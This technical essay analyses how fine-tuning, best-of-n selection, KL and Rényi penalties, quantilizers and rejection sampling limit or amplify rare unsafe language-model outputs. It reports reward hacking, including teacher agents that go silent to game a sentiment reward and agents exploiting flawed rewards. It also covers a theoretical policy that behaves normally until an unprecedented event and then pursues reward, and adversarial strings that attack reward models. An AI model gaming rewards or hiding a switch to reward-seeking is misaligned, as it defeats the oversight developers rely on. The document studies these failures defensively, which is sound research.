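The most basic objection is that the method needs a base distribution that is already safe. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where such a distribution would come from. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* explores one answer, which is to train a model on human text and prompt it to write as a good person would. But the model might imitate someone who merely believes they are good, and a search through many samples could turn up an imitation of a deceptive AI. A commenter on that post considers such flaws in the base distribution more important than the safety lost through selection. The cap result supports this concern, because if the base model is unsafe 1% of the time, a quantilizer with α = 0.01 has no safety guarantee.

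Choosing α is also hard. *Embedded Agency* describes it as a dial that seems to improve performance as the risk rises, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. The gains may be modest too. Selecting the best thousandth of outputs applies about 10 bits of selection, but a simple sampler needs around 1,000 draws to find one such output. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model, because any more powerful version is also more dangerous. A commenter replies that the right comparison is with systems that maximise reward without any generative model.

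*Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method in the agents it builds. MIRI's partial answer is that a quantilizer will seldom build a maximiser if the base distribution makes building one very unlikely. This again depends on the base distribution, since the quantilizer is at most 1/α times as likely to build a maximiser as an agent sampling from that distribution.

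Taylor showed that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If the density ratio is capped at 10 for each decision, a sequence of six decisions can still become a million times as likely, so a guarantee for one decision can become useless over many decisions.

Carey tested the idea in three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. In each task the available reward differed from what the designer wanted. The quantilizers were networks that imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations. They beat reinforcement learning agents in all three tasks, because those agents exploited the flawed reward. Compared with ordinary imitation, a quantilizer using the top 1% did substantially better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. Only pinball met the conditions of the guarantee, and its data contained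 just 380 recorded games, so the top 1% was about four games. The experiments support the case against unrestricted maximisation, but they're far too small to test one-in-a-million failures.

### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection is easier to run. It draws n outputs from the base model, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. It can return y only if at least one of the n draws is y, which happens with probability at most n · p(y), so the density ratio is at most n.

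How often best-of-n returns an unsafe output depends on the scorer. If it ranks every unsafe output below every safe one, the program returns an unsafe output only when all n draws are unsafe, so

q(U) = εⁿ

If the scorer ranks the unsafe outputs first, a single unsafe draw is enough:

q(U) = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ nε

The approximation holds when nε is small. At a base rate of one in a million, two draws and a perfect scorer reduce the rate to one in a trillion, and 16 draws reduce it to 10⁻⁹⁶. If the scorer instead ranks unsafe outputs highest, 16 draws raise the rate to about 16 in a million, or almost half a million unsafe replies in 31 billion weekly messages. A perfect ranking reduces the rate by a larger factor when unsafe outputs are rarer, whereas a fixed penalty multiplies the odds by the same factor at any base rate. Best-of-n never removes unsafe outputs entirely, because all n draws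 could be unsafe.

Real scorers fall between these extremes. Suppose a scorer ranks six-sevenths of the unsafe probability last but the remaining seventh first. With 16 draws, the unsafe rate is about 2.3 in a million, more than double the base rate. Selection raises the unsafe rate once more than about 1/n of the unsafe probability ranks first. If the scorer instead treats that seventh like ordinary safe outputs, selection can lower the rate only about sevenfold, however large n is. Such errors place the same limit on an infinite penalty.

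Commenters on *Explained simply quantilizers* recommend best-of-n as a simple approximation to a quantilizer. Taylor's optimality result implies that the exact quantilizer with α = 1/n has at least as high an expected reward as best-of-n under the same density ratio cap of n. But using the exact quantilizer requires finding the score threshold for the top 1/n of outputs, whereas best-of-n only requires scoring n samples.

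The cap of n is loose for common outputs, because a probability of one half can at most double. For the same reason, a formula that researchers often use for the KL divergence of best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, can overstate the true value. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without bound and gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. For rare outputs that score highest, the density ratio does come close to n.

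Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest average reward attainable at each KL divergence for a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-n came close to that limit on both, while PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, remained well below it. But average reward would barely change if unsafe outputs rose from one to 16 in a million.

### Why a bound per token is weak

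So far the bounds have applied to whole outputs. A language model chooses one token at a time, and it is much easier to limit each choice. But the density ratio of an output is the product of the ratios of its tokens, so a cap that looks strict for one token can be very loose for the whole text. A cap of 1.05 per token allows an output of 500 tokens to become

1.05⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁰

times as likely.

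If an unsafe string of 500 tokens has a total probability of one in a million, and every token is equally likely given those before it, each token has a probability of about 0.973. A per-token cap of 1.05 allows each of these probabilities to rise to 1, and the model would then produce the string every time. To guarantee a cap of 10 on the whole string, the per-token cap would have to be about 1.0046.

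Floors weaken in the same way. A floor of 0.95 per token allows a 500-token output to become about 140 billion times less likely, if safe alternatives at each step can absorb the probability. An unsafe answer of one token can become at most 5% less likely under the same floor.

Nucleus sampling, a common decoding method, already imposes caps of this size. It keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, discards the rest and renormalises. With a total of 95%, no token becomes more than 1.053 times as likely. Over 500 tokens, these increases can multiply the probability of a text by up to about 10¹¹. Nucleus sampling removes unlikely tokens, but an unsafe text made entirely of likely tokens can remain possible and become more probable.

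Token-level limits are popular because a program can compute them exactly from the two models' next-token probabilities. *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024) does this and proposes estimating the KL divergence over whole outputs by sampling. Sampling works for an average like the KL divergence, but it can't reliably verify a cap on the density ratio, because the string with the highest ratio may never appear in the sample.

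*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) combines a capable model that may have memorised copyrighted books with a smaller one trained only on openly licensed text. At each step, it mixes the two models' next-token distributions, staying as close to the capable model as it can while keeping the mixture's KL divergence from the smaller model within a limit. The limits add up over the text, so a limit of k per token for up to 200 tokens gives a total limit of 200k.

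A KL budget limits only an average, but He and colleagues also test a version that limits the largest density ratio. The smallest limit in their main experiments was 0.1 per token, or 20 in total. If that total is a limit on the log density ratio in nats, it would permit a ratio of e²⁰, or about 485 million. The formal guarantee would then be useless for an output with a base rate of one in a million, though it could still matter for a long passage that the smaller model would almost never reproduce.

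The measured results are better than the guarantee might suggest. In one pairing, the method closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between Llama 3.1 70B, the capable model, and the smaller one. It still scored 0.53 for factual accuracy, compared with 0.09 for the smaller model alone. The two models tend to disagree most when the capable one recites memorised text, so a limit can block much of the copying without affecting most other tokens. Letting unused allowance accumulate for later tokens also gave He and colleagues better results than fixing the same limit at every step. A fixed limit can be too strict at the few tokens where the models have good reason to differ, even though it permits an enormous total over the whole text.

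## KL budgets and the amplification of rare outputs

A cap of 100 on the density ratio is stricter than a KL budget of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The cap limits the logarithm of the density ratio to 4.6 for every output, while the budget limits only its average over the outputs of q. If the base model is unsafe once in a million draws, the cap keeps the unsafe rate at or below one in 10,000, but the budget allows it to reach 38%.

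### The highest unsafe rate each budget permits

Write u for the reweighted model's unsafe rate q(U). The cheapest way to reach a given u, in KL divergence, is to multiply the probability of every unsafe output by the same factor, u/ε, and that of every safe output by (1 − u)/(1 − ε). Varying the factor within either group only adds to the divergence. We can therefore treat the problem as if there were just two outcomes, safe and unsafe:

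KL(q‖p) ≥ u ln(u/ε) + (1 − u) ln((1 − u)/(1 − ε))

At u = 0.38, unsafe outputs are about 380,000 times as likely as before, a factor whose natural logarithm is 12.8. They make up 38% of the draws, so they contribute 4.9 nats to the average. The safe outputs have become rarer and contribute −0.3 nats, for a total KL divergence of 4.6 nats. This distribution is also an exponential tilt, so ideal training with a reward that favours all unsafe outputs equally would produce it.

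The chi-squared divergence lies between the cap and the KL budget. It averages the density ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ²(q‖p) = Σ q(y)²/p(y) − 1

With two outcomes it equals (u − ε)²/(ε(1 − ε)), which reaches 99 when u is just under 1%.

| Limit | Highest unsafe rate if ε is one in a million | Unsafe replies among 31 billion | Highest unsafe rate if ε is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
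| Cap of 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Chi-squared budget of 99 | 1 in 100 | 308 million | 1 in 3,200 |
| KL budget of ln 100 | 38 in 100 | 11.8 billion | 25 in 100 |

A model that satisfies the cap also satisfies both budgets, because an average can't exceed the largest value. But a model can satisfy both budgets and still exceed the cap. In the worst case, unsafe outputs become about 10,000 times as likely under the chi-squared budget and 380,000 times as likely under the KL budget.

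The last column shows that a safer base model helps little under a KL budget. Making unsafe outputs a thousand times rarer in the base model lowers the ceiling a thousandfold under the cap and about 32-fold under the chi-squared budget, but only from 38% to 25% under the KL budget. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of an output's rarity, so the ceiling is very roughly the budget divided by ln(1/ε). With ε at one in a million, a budget of 0.1 nats permits an unsafe rate of 1.2%, a budget of 1 nat permits 9.5%, and a budget of 13.8 nats, which is ln(1/ε), permits 100%.

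Distributionally robust optimisation, which plans for the worst distribution near an estimated one, treats the same problem in reverse, working back from an acceptable failure rate to the base rate it requires. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) cites a result by Hu and Hong that limiting a failure's probability under every distribution within a KL budget is equivalent to setting a stricter limit for the original distribution alone. That limit can be absurdly low, since guaranteeing an unsafe rate of one in 10,000 under a budget of 4.6 nats would require a base rate of about 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

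All three limits belong to one family, the Rényi divergences. For an order a above 1,

Dₐ(q‖p) = ln(Σ p(y) · (q(y)/p(y))ᵃ) / (a − 1)

As a approaches 1 this becomes the KL divergence. At a = 2 it is ln(1 + χ²), and as a goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio. The table therefore compares a single Rényi budget, ln 100, at orders infinity, 2 and 1. For a Rényi budget B, Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, gives a bound on the probability of any set of bad outcomes:

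u ≤ (e^B · ε)^((a − 1)/a)

At order 10, a budget of ln 100 keeps the unsafe rate below about 2.5 in 10,000, which is close to the cap's guarantee. As the order approaches 1, the exponent goes to zero and the bound weakens to u ≤ 1, so the KL figure has to come from the exact calculation.

Work on rare events outside machine learning reaches similar conclusions. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) recommends Rényi divergences when the uncertainty concerns a distribution's tail. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and $f$-divergence* (2021) finds that a chi-squared budget can halve the exponent of a power-law tail. If the probability of a loss above x originally fell as 1/x⁴, it might fall only as 1/x² in the worst case. The table's increase from one in 10,000 to one in 100 follows the same square-root relationship.

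### What suppression costs

None of these budgets prevents suppression. Removing the unsafe set completely, as the safe-conditioned distribution does, uses about a millionth of a nat of KL(q‖p). Raising the unsafe rate to 1% uses 0.08 nats, about 80,000 times as much, but a budget of 4.6 nats easily allows either change. The reward then determines whether rare unsafe outputs disappear or multiply.

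The reversed divergence, KL(p‖q), averages over p and is infinite if removal is exact, so no finite budget allows exact removal. But lowering the unsafe rate from one in a million to one in a trillion requires only about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ nats, and lowering it to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ requires about 0.0002. Being unable to reach exactly zero has no practical importance for safety, since a rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would never produce an unsafe output in any realistic amount of traffic.

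Limiting KL(p‖q) protects against amplification even less than limiting KL(q‖p). Almost all of the base model's outputs are safe, so a budget of ln 100 lets each of them become 100 times rarer, and the unsafe rate can rise to 99%. Limiting the sum of the two divergences, known as the Jeffreys divergence, lowers the ceiling only slightly, from 38% under KL(q‖p) alone to 35%.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

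Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely to limit the damage from errors in the reward if large errors are common enough. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" splits the reward into the true value of an output and an error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than e^(−kt) for every k > 0. The paper's central theorem applies if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model and has a finite mean. For any target average reward and any KL limit above zero, some distribution then reaches the target while its KL divergence from the base model stays below the limit.

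The proof constructs one. Choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of a reward above t to c/t, for some constant c. These outputs are each worth more than t, so together they add roughly c or more to the average reward. The KL cost is at most about

(c/t) · ln(1/P(reward > t))

For a heavy-tailed reward, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost vanishes as t increases.

Suppose the original probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, and c is 10. At t = 1,000, the construction raises this probability from one in a billion to 1%, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. At t = 1 million, it raises the probability from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. The average reward rises by at least about 10 in both cases. If the original probability were e^(−t) instead, the KL divergence would be about 10 nats at either threshold, so raising t would not reduce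 it.

This problem particularly affects rare outputs. In the second case, the high-reward outputs become ten trillion times as likely, but the reweighted model still matches the base model in all but about one output in 100,000, so a reviewer reading a few thousand samples would probably see no difference.

For language models, the theorem also requires the reward to depend only on the finished text, as it does in standard RLHF. The error need not be independent of the true value. To conclude that the outputs get no better, Kwa and colleagues also assume that the true value is light-tailed. The average true value must then approach the base model's as the KL divergence goes to zero, even while the average reward grows without limit.

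If the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty raises the average true value indefinitely. Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. In their example, the result fails even though the error averages zero at every level of true value, because only outputs of middling value have any error. Selecting for very high reward then picks middling outputs with large positive errors, and the average true value does not improve.

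The problem can persist under a different selection method. Kwa and colleagues also consider keeping only the base model's outputs above a reward threshold, much as a quantilizer does. If the reward's error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value returns to the base model's level as the threshold rises.

#### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

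The evidence so far suggests that reward models' scores are not heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with both models and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores were mostly close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

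Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for strings that Starling would score highly. A model that produced the best string 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, but its average reward would be less than 0.03 higher. Selecting ordinary high-scoring outputs would gain far more reward for the same divergence. The string's reward was too modest to make up for the divergence it added, because its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340.

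These tests are inconclusive because the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues note that a model with a maximum output length has finitely many outputs, so its rewards are bounded and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The theorem is relevant to such a model only if its rewards follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values.

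*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the online post that preceded the paper, gives reasons to expect heavier tails in future. Wealth and financial returns are heavy-tailed, and agents that exploit bugs in physics simulators sometimes reach values thousands of times higher than normal. A judge who scores on an unbounded scale might also be tricked into giving an enormous score.

A commenter on the post objected that rewards large enough to change the model's behaviour should be outliers that developers could catch during training. The reply conceded part of this and changed a claim that detection might be "impossible" to "difficult". The remaining concern was a future system that optimises well in situations it never met in training, or in ways people can't inspect. Another exchange concerned the case where true value is also heavy-tailed, which makes almost any outcome possible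 at low KL divergence, including a very good one.

The theorem also shows only that bad distributions exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow during actual training.

The post suggests two fixes, capping the density ratio and bounding the reward. Bounding the reward rules out the theorem's extreme case but does little for a known class of rare unsafe outputs. In the earlier example, a reward gap of only 2 was enough to make almost every output unsafe. Bounding the reward can also distort the goal. A stock-trading agent with clipped rewards gets the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

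### Replacing KL with a Rényi penalty

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose keeping the reward as it is and limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 instead. Unless the budget is large enough to let q produce only the highest-scoring outputs, the best distribution is then

q(y) ∝ p(y) · max(r(y) − t, 0)^(1/(a − 1))

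The budget determines the threshold t. The formula gives zero probability to outputs with rewards below t, and above t the weight grows as a power of the reward. At order 2 the weight grows linearly, so if t is 0, an output with reward 3 gets three times the weight of one with reward 1. An exponential tilt with β = 0.1 would give it 485 million times the weight.

The slower growth of the weights limits the influence of extremely high rewards. Zhang and colleagues credit the truncation with this, but it acts on low rewards.

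Truncation does matter for suppression, though, because no finite reward deduction for unsafe outputs reduces their probability to zero under a KL penalty. With a penalty of β times the chi-squared divergence, and rewards otherwise equal, a deduction λ of slightly more than 2β is enough, because the marginal penalty stays finite as their probability approaches zero. At λ = 2β, the KL-penalised solution would reduce the probability of unsafe outputs only about sevenfold. However, the chi-squared solution can also entirely remove safe outputs with low rewards, so it is less suitable for a developer who wants to keep unusual harmless replies.

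The main guarantee is that a fixed Rényi budget limits the gain in average reward. It assumes that the reward is sub-Weibull, meaning that the probability of a deviation larger than x is at most 2exp(−(x/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. Normal distributions have θ = 2, exponential ones have θ = 1, and smaller values allow heavy tails. The bound on the gain grows as (budget + constant)^(1/θ).

This assumption excludes the power laws that often describe wealth and financial returns, which were among the reasons for expecting heavy tails. A simpler argument, using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, covers only those with finite variance. It shows that a chi-squared budget of 99 can raise the average reward by at most √99, or about 10, standard deviations.

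A limit on average reward also doesn't keep unsafe outputs rare. The chi-squared budget in the table, which is a Rényi budget of ln 100 at order 2, permits an unsafe rate of 1%. Rényi budgets of the same size at higher orders permit lower rates because they approach the cap.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Since ordinary reward scores are light-tailed, they made the tails heavier by raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. They judged the results with a stronger reward model that was not used in training. The judge's scores rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, while the training reward kept climbing, but rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

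In a further test, a model was trained to attack a reward model with strings of tokens that need not mean anything. With the KL penalty, the attacked reward model's scores again kept rising after an outside reward model's scores began to fall. With penalties of orders 2 and 4, both sets of scores rose and then flattened.

Both tests used β = 1. For any distribution, a Rényi divergence of higher order is at least as large as the KL divergence, so the same β imposes a heavier penalty. Some of the improvement may therefore come from stronger regularisation rather than the shape of the penalty. The first test used only 128 held-out prompts, which is enough to show a collapse in average quality but too few to measure one-in-a-million outputs.

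### Staying close to a model of a trusted policy

So far the base model has served as the reference for safe behaviour, but it is only a predictive model of something a developer might trust more, such as careful human writers. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping a system close to the predictor does not keep it close to the people being predicted. They call the rule by which a system chooses its actions its policy. A language model's policy is its distribution over the next token.

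Suppose the trusted humans, whose distribution is h, never take some harmful action, and the predictor p gives it a probability of one in a million. KL(h‖p) is then about a millionth of a nat, so the predictor is excellent by the usual measure. If the reweighted distribution q equals p, KL(q‖p) is zero, but KL(q‖h) is infinite because q can take the harmful action and the humans never do. With a budget of 4.6 nats for KL(q‖p), q could take the harmful action 38% of the time.

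The argument has four premises:

1. A careful predictor gives some probability to actions the humans would never take, because in a new situation it can't be sure what they would do.
2. Reinforcement learning can find those actions and amplify them.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward tend to have short descriptions.
4. A careful predictor is especially reluctant to rule out behaviour with a short description.

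The formal version uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of prediction that averages over every computable hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. For any hypothesis about how the humans behave, there is a second program that agrees with it until some unprecedented event, then switches to pursuing reward. The two programs have made identical predictions so far, so existing data cannot favour either. If the switch adds 20 bits to the program, the second keeps at least 2⁻²⁰ of the first one's weight, or about one in a million. A system trained with reinforcement learning can then wait for the event and switch to pursuing reward, using a total of about 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, of its KL budget.

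More training data helps very little. Some simple events that had never happened will occur in the new data, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that still hasn't happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The safe KL budget therefore stays small even for a predictor trained on a vast amount of human behaviour.

#### The silent teacher

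To see whether something similar happens in a real system, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, played the student and also served as the teacher's base model. The agent's reward was how positive the student's replies were, as scored by an automatic sentiment classifier. They capped the agent's total KL divergence from the base model at 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode.

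The agents with a KL budget of 20 nats learned to send empty replies. When the teacher was silent, the student was silent too, and the classifier scored the student's silence as neutral, at 0.5. The agents used much of their budget on the first few empty replies. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing it added almost no KL divergence. The agents with 10 nats did the same with only partial success. When asked to compare transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the base model to the 20-nat agents 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agents 85% of the time.

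A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the base model shows it once in 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations in the training data consisted of a teacher repeatedly ignoring a student. If they are right, the agents moved further from the human data than from the base model. In longer episodes with the same total budget, the teacher's silences were at least as frequent, although the divergence per token was lower. A developer who monitors only the average divergence per token could miss this.

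The experiment supports the premises about amplification and simple behaviour. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test whether high-reward policies are generally simple, since silence would be simple whatever reward it earned. They also acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic and that current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

By the two-outcome calculation, outcomes that are unlikely under the base policy are sure to remain very unlikely only when the KL budget is far smaller than ln(1/ε). At 10 nats, an outcome with a base rate of one in a million can reach 76%, even if the base policy is the trusted one. The paper's introduction therefore overstates what a KL budget guarantees when it says that such outcomes will remain very unlikely.

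#### A predictor that asks for help

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic predictor, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis that is still plausible given the data. If three such hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.01 and 0, the predictor gives it 0. These minimum probabilities usually sum to less than one, and the system asks a human for help with the remaining probability, much as consensus sampling abstains when its models disagree.

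With a suitable setting, the true description of the humans stays in the plausible set with high probability. When it does, the pessimistic probability of an action never exceeds the human one. Any policy within a given KL budget of the pessimistic predictor is therefore within the same budget of the humans, and it gives probability zero to actions the humans never take. The guarantee is weaker for actions they take once in a million times, because the budget allows the same amplification of these as before.

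Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation. Several separately trained models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same hypothesis. In theory, the need for help fades over time.

Critics object mainly that a system that avoids anything a human might never do can't easily do what no human has managed. People can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria, and might reasonably reward either, even if some of the steps would never have occurred to them. These critics argue that judgements of outcomes therefore generalise to new situations better than examples of behaviour do, so a developer who wants superhuman results needs a more direct definition of good and bad. Others doubt that the difference is fundamental, because if past rewards are a reliable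 guide to a new situation, past behaviour may be too. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method could limit superhuman performance and aim for a system that is "decently" superhuman without being catastrophic.

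## Exact zero: fine-tuning against rejection at sampling time

A program that tests every output and discards the unsafe ones can lower their probability to exactly zero, provided the test is perfect. Fine-tuning a softmax language model can't do this, however long the training lasts. The difference between zero and 10⁻¹⁰⁰ has no practical importance, but the remaining unsafe rate depends on what the network learned and, if outputs are filtered, also on the errors of the classifier that tests them.

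### Why fine-tuning leaves every output possible

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, point out that, because a softmax never gives a token zero probability, any output the model could produce before fine-tuning remains possible afterwards. This applies to PPO and to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call a change of this kind support-preserving:

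q(y) > 0 whenever p(y) > 0

An exponential tilt with a finite penalty is support-preserving, and one with an infinite penalty is not.

Fine-tuning that preserves support can still make an output's probability arbitrarily small. A token whose score is 231 below another's has a probability under 10⁻¹⁰⁰. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports how reinforcement learning on reasoning problems changed a model's perplexity, which is 2 if the model gives each token of a text a probability of one half on average, and higher if the text is less likely. For Claude Sonnet 4's solutions to one set of competition mathematics problems, perplexity rose from 1.70 under the base model to 2.12 under the trained one. At those values, a 1,000-token solution becomes about 10⁹⁶ times less likely but remains possible.

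Rounding and nucleus sampling do set some token probabilities to exactly zero in deployed systems, but the tokens affected are those that are unlikely at each step, whether or not they are unsafe.

The wording of safety claims can obscure whether the probability of an unsafe output is zero or only close to zero. In probability theory, an event that happens "almost surely" has a probability of exactly one. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, use the phrase for a probability "approaching one", which still allows some unsafe outputs. Their method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and steers generation by tracking how well the text so far meets the safety constraints.

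### Deleting a token at each step

Kim and colleagues give the example of an unsafe set made up of every text containing the word "malaria". If that word is a single token, a program can set the token's probability to zero at every step and renormalise the rest. The word then never appears, but the relative probabilities of the permitted texts change.

For example, a model might write about mosquitoes half the time and gardening the other half. The forbidden word appears in 90% of the mosquito texts and none of the gardening texts.

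| Text | Base model | Safe-conditioned distribution | After token deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquitoes, with the word | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Mosquitoes, without the word | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Gardening | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The base model writes a permitted mosquito text one-tenth as often as a gardening text. The safe-conditioned distribution keeps that ratio, but token deletion makes the two equally common because it blocks the forbidden word only when it is about to appear, after the model has already started writing about mosquitoes.

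To reproduce the safe-conditioned distribution token by token, the program would have to look ahead. Let V be the probability that the base model, continuing from a given partial text, will finish with a safe output. Bayes' rule gives the correct probability for the next token:

p_S(token | text so far) = p(token | text so far) · V(text with the token added) / V(text so far)

In the example, V is 0.1 once the model has chosen mosquitoes and 0.55 before it chooses, so the probability of choosing mosquitoes should be 0.5 × 0.1/0.55, or 0.09.

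The distortion is much smaller for rare outputs. Token deletion changes a text only if the base model would have written the forbidden word, so at a base rate of one in a million, it changes about one text in a million. A bigger difficulty is that few serious harms correspond to a single token. A model that can't name a chemical can describe it in other words, and the text it has already written may lead it to do so.

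### The impossibility theorem

Kim and colleagues prove that if P ≠ NP, there exist an efficient base model and an efficient safety test for which no efficient token-by-token model matches the safe-conditioned distribution exactly (Theorem 1). P ≠ NP is the widely believed but unproven conjecture that some problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but no method that always finds one quickly. "Quickly" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

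The proof uses a base model that writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed answer. One such puzzle is

(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₃)

The answer x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0 makes both brackets true. Changing x₁ to 0 makes the first bracket false. The test accepts a text only if the answer solves the puzzle, which is easy to check.

1. The safe-conditioned distribution contains every puzzle that has a solution, paired with each of its solutions, and no puzzle without one.
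2. A token-by-token model with the same distribution would therefore give the opening of a text, the puzzle itself, a positive probability exactly when the puzzle has a solution.
3. Anyone could compute that probability by running the model once over the puzzle, multiplying the token probabilities.
4. This would be a quick way to decide whether any such puzzle has a solution. The problem, called 3SAT, has no quick method if P ≠ NP.

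In terms of the lookahead formula, the model would have to know whether V is zero before it writes any of the answer.

A strict softmax model can't give any text a probability of zero, so the conclusion holds for it without a conjecture. The theorem is useful for models that can assign zero probability, for instance by deleting tokens.

The theorem shows that some combinations of model and test are impossible to match, but Kim and colleagues describe others that are easy. If each word the base model produced depended only on the previous few, a program could build the exact distribution of outputs that avoid a forbidden word. Safety alone is also easy to achieve, because a model can satisfy any constraint by always producing the same permitted sentence. The theorem concerns achieving safety while keeping all safe outputs in their exact original proportions.

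The theorem also does not limit how close an approximation can get. When one output in a million is unsafe, even the unchanged base model is an excellent approximation, but the remaining difference consists of the unsafe outputs.

### GUARD: a trained proposal plus rejection

The theorem doesn't apply to rejection sampling, which can discard an unsafe output and sample again. Rejection sampling from the base model produces exactly the safe-conditioned distribution, but it is slow if outputs rarely pass. Kim and colleagues' method, GUARD, first trains a proposal distribution whose outputs pass more often, then applies rejection sampling to it.

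Write r for the proposal, r_S for the distribution of its outputs that pass, and A for its acceptance rate, the probability that one draw passes. Theorem 2 states that

KL(p_S‖r) = KL(p_S‖r_S) − ln A

This is the identity derived earlier for fully safe distributions, with the proposal in place of the base model. The first term on the right measures how far GUARD's outputs are from the ideal, and the second measures how much work it wastes. Neither term can be negative, so training that reduces the left-hand side limits both.

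Kim and colleagues trained the proposal with distributional policy gradient. This method draws outputs from the current proposal, discards those that fail the test and raises the probability of those that pass. It uses importance weights to aim for the right proportions. As the proposal improves, more draws pass and training speeds up. To avoid a slow start, they first fine-tuned the model on passing outputs they had collected by asking for what they wanted in the prompt.

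In one experiment, Gemma-2B, a small open model, had to write 30 tokens containing the word "amazing". It did so unprompted about once in 435 attempts, an acceptance rate of 0.0023. GUARD raised this to 0.416, or about 2.4 draws per accepted text. With the best training method, the outputs had a KL term of 0.633 nats. Kim and colleagues also tried a crude method that lets the base model write 29 tokens and forces "amazing" as the last one if it hasn't appeared. This always satisfies the constraint, but its KL divergence from the ideal was 6.06 nats. The method doesn't raise the probability of texts in which the word comes up naturally, so they remain about 435 times less likely than they should be, which corresponds to a divergence of about ln 435, or 6.08 nats.

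In the second experiment, a version of GPT-2 trained on short stories received a sad opening and had to end the story with a sentence that a classifier scored above 0.98 for positivity. The acceptance rate rose from 0.005 to 0.306. Prompting alone also raised acceptance in both experiments, but it made the texts more alike and tended to introduce the required word or mood too early.

Both experiments used constraints that the base model seldom met. But when unsafe outputs are rare, almost every draw passes, so the trained proposal has little room to improve the acceptance rate. GUARD's training would help on prompts where most replies are unsafe. If only one reply in 1,000 passed, plain rejection would take 1,000 draws on average to get one that passes, while a proposal with an acceptance rate of 0.4 would take 2.5.

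### Rejection with an imperfect classifier

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GUARD can still produce undesirable outputs if the filter misjudges them. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of unsafe outputs and wrongly rejects 1% of safe ones. Rejection then multiplies the odds of an unsafe output by

miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate) = 0.01/0.99 ≈ 1/99

A base rate of one in a million falls to about one in a hundred million. At 31 billion replies a week, the number of unsafe replies drops from 31,000 to about 313. An exponential tilt with λ/β = 4.6 has the same effect, so an imperfect filter is equivalent to a moderate finite penalty.

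The classifier rejects about 310 million first drafts a week, and only about one in 10,000 of those is unsafe. The rest are false alarms. A 1% increase in computing would be minor for most services, but users might notice if the classifier consistently rejected harmless answers on certain subjects.

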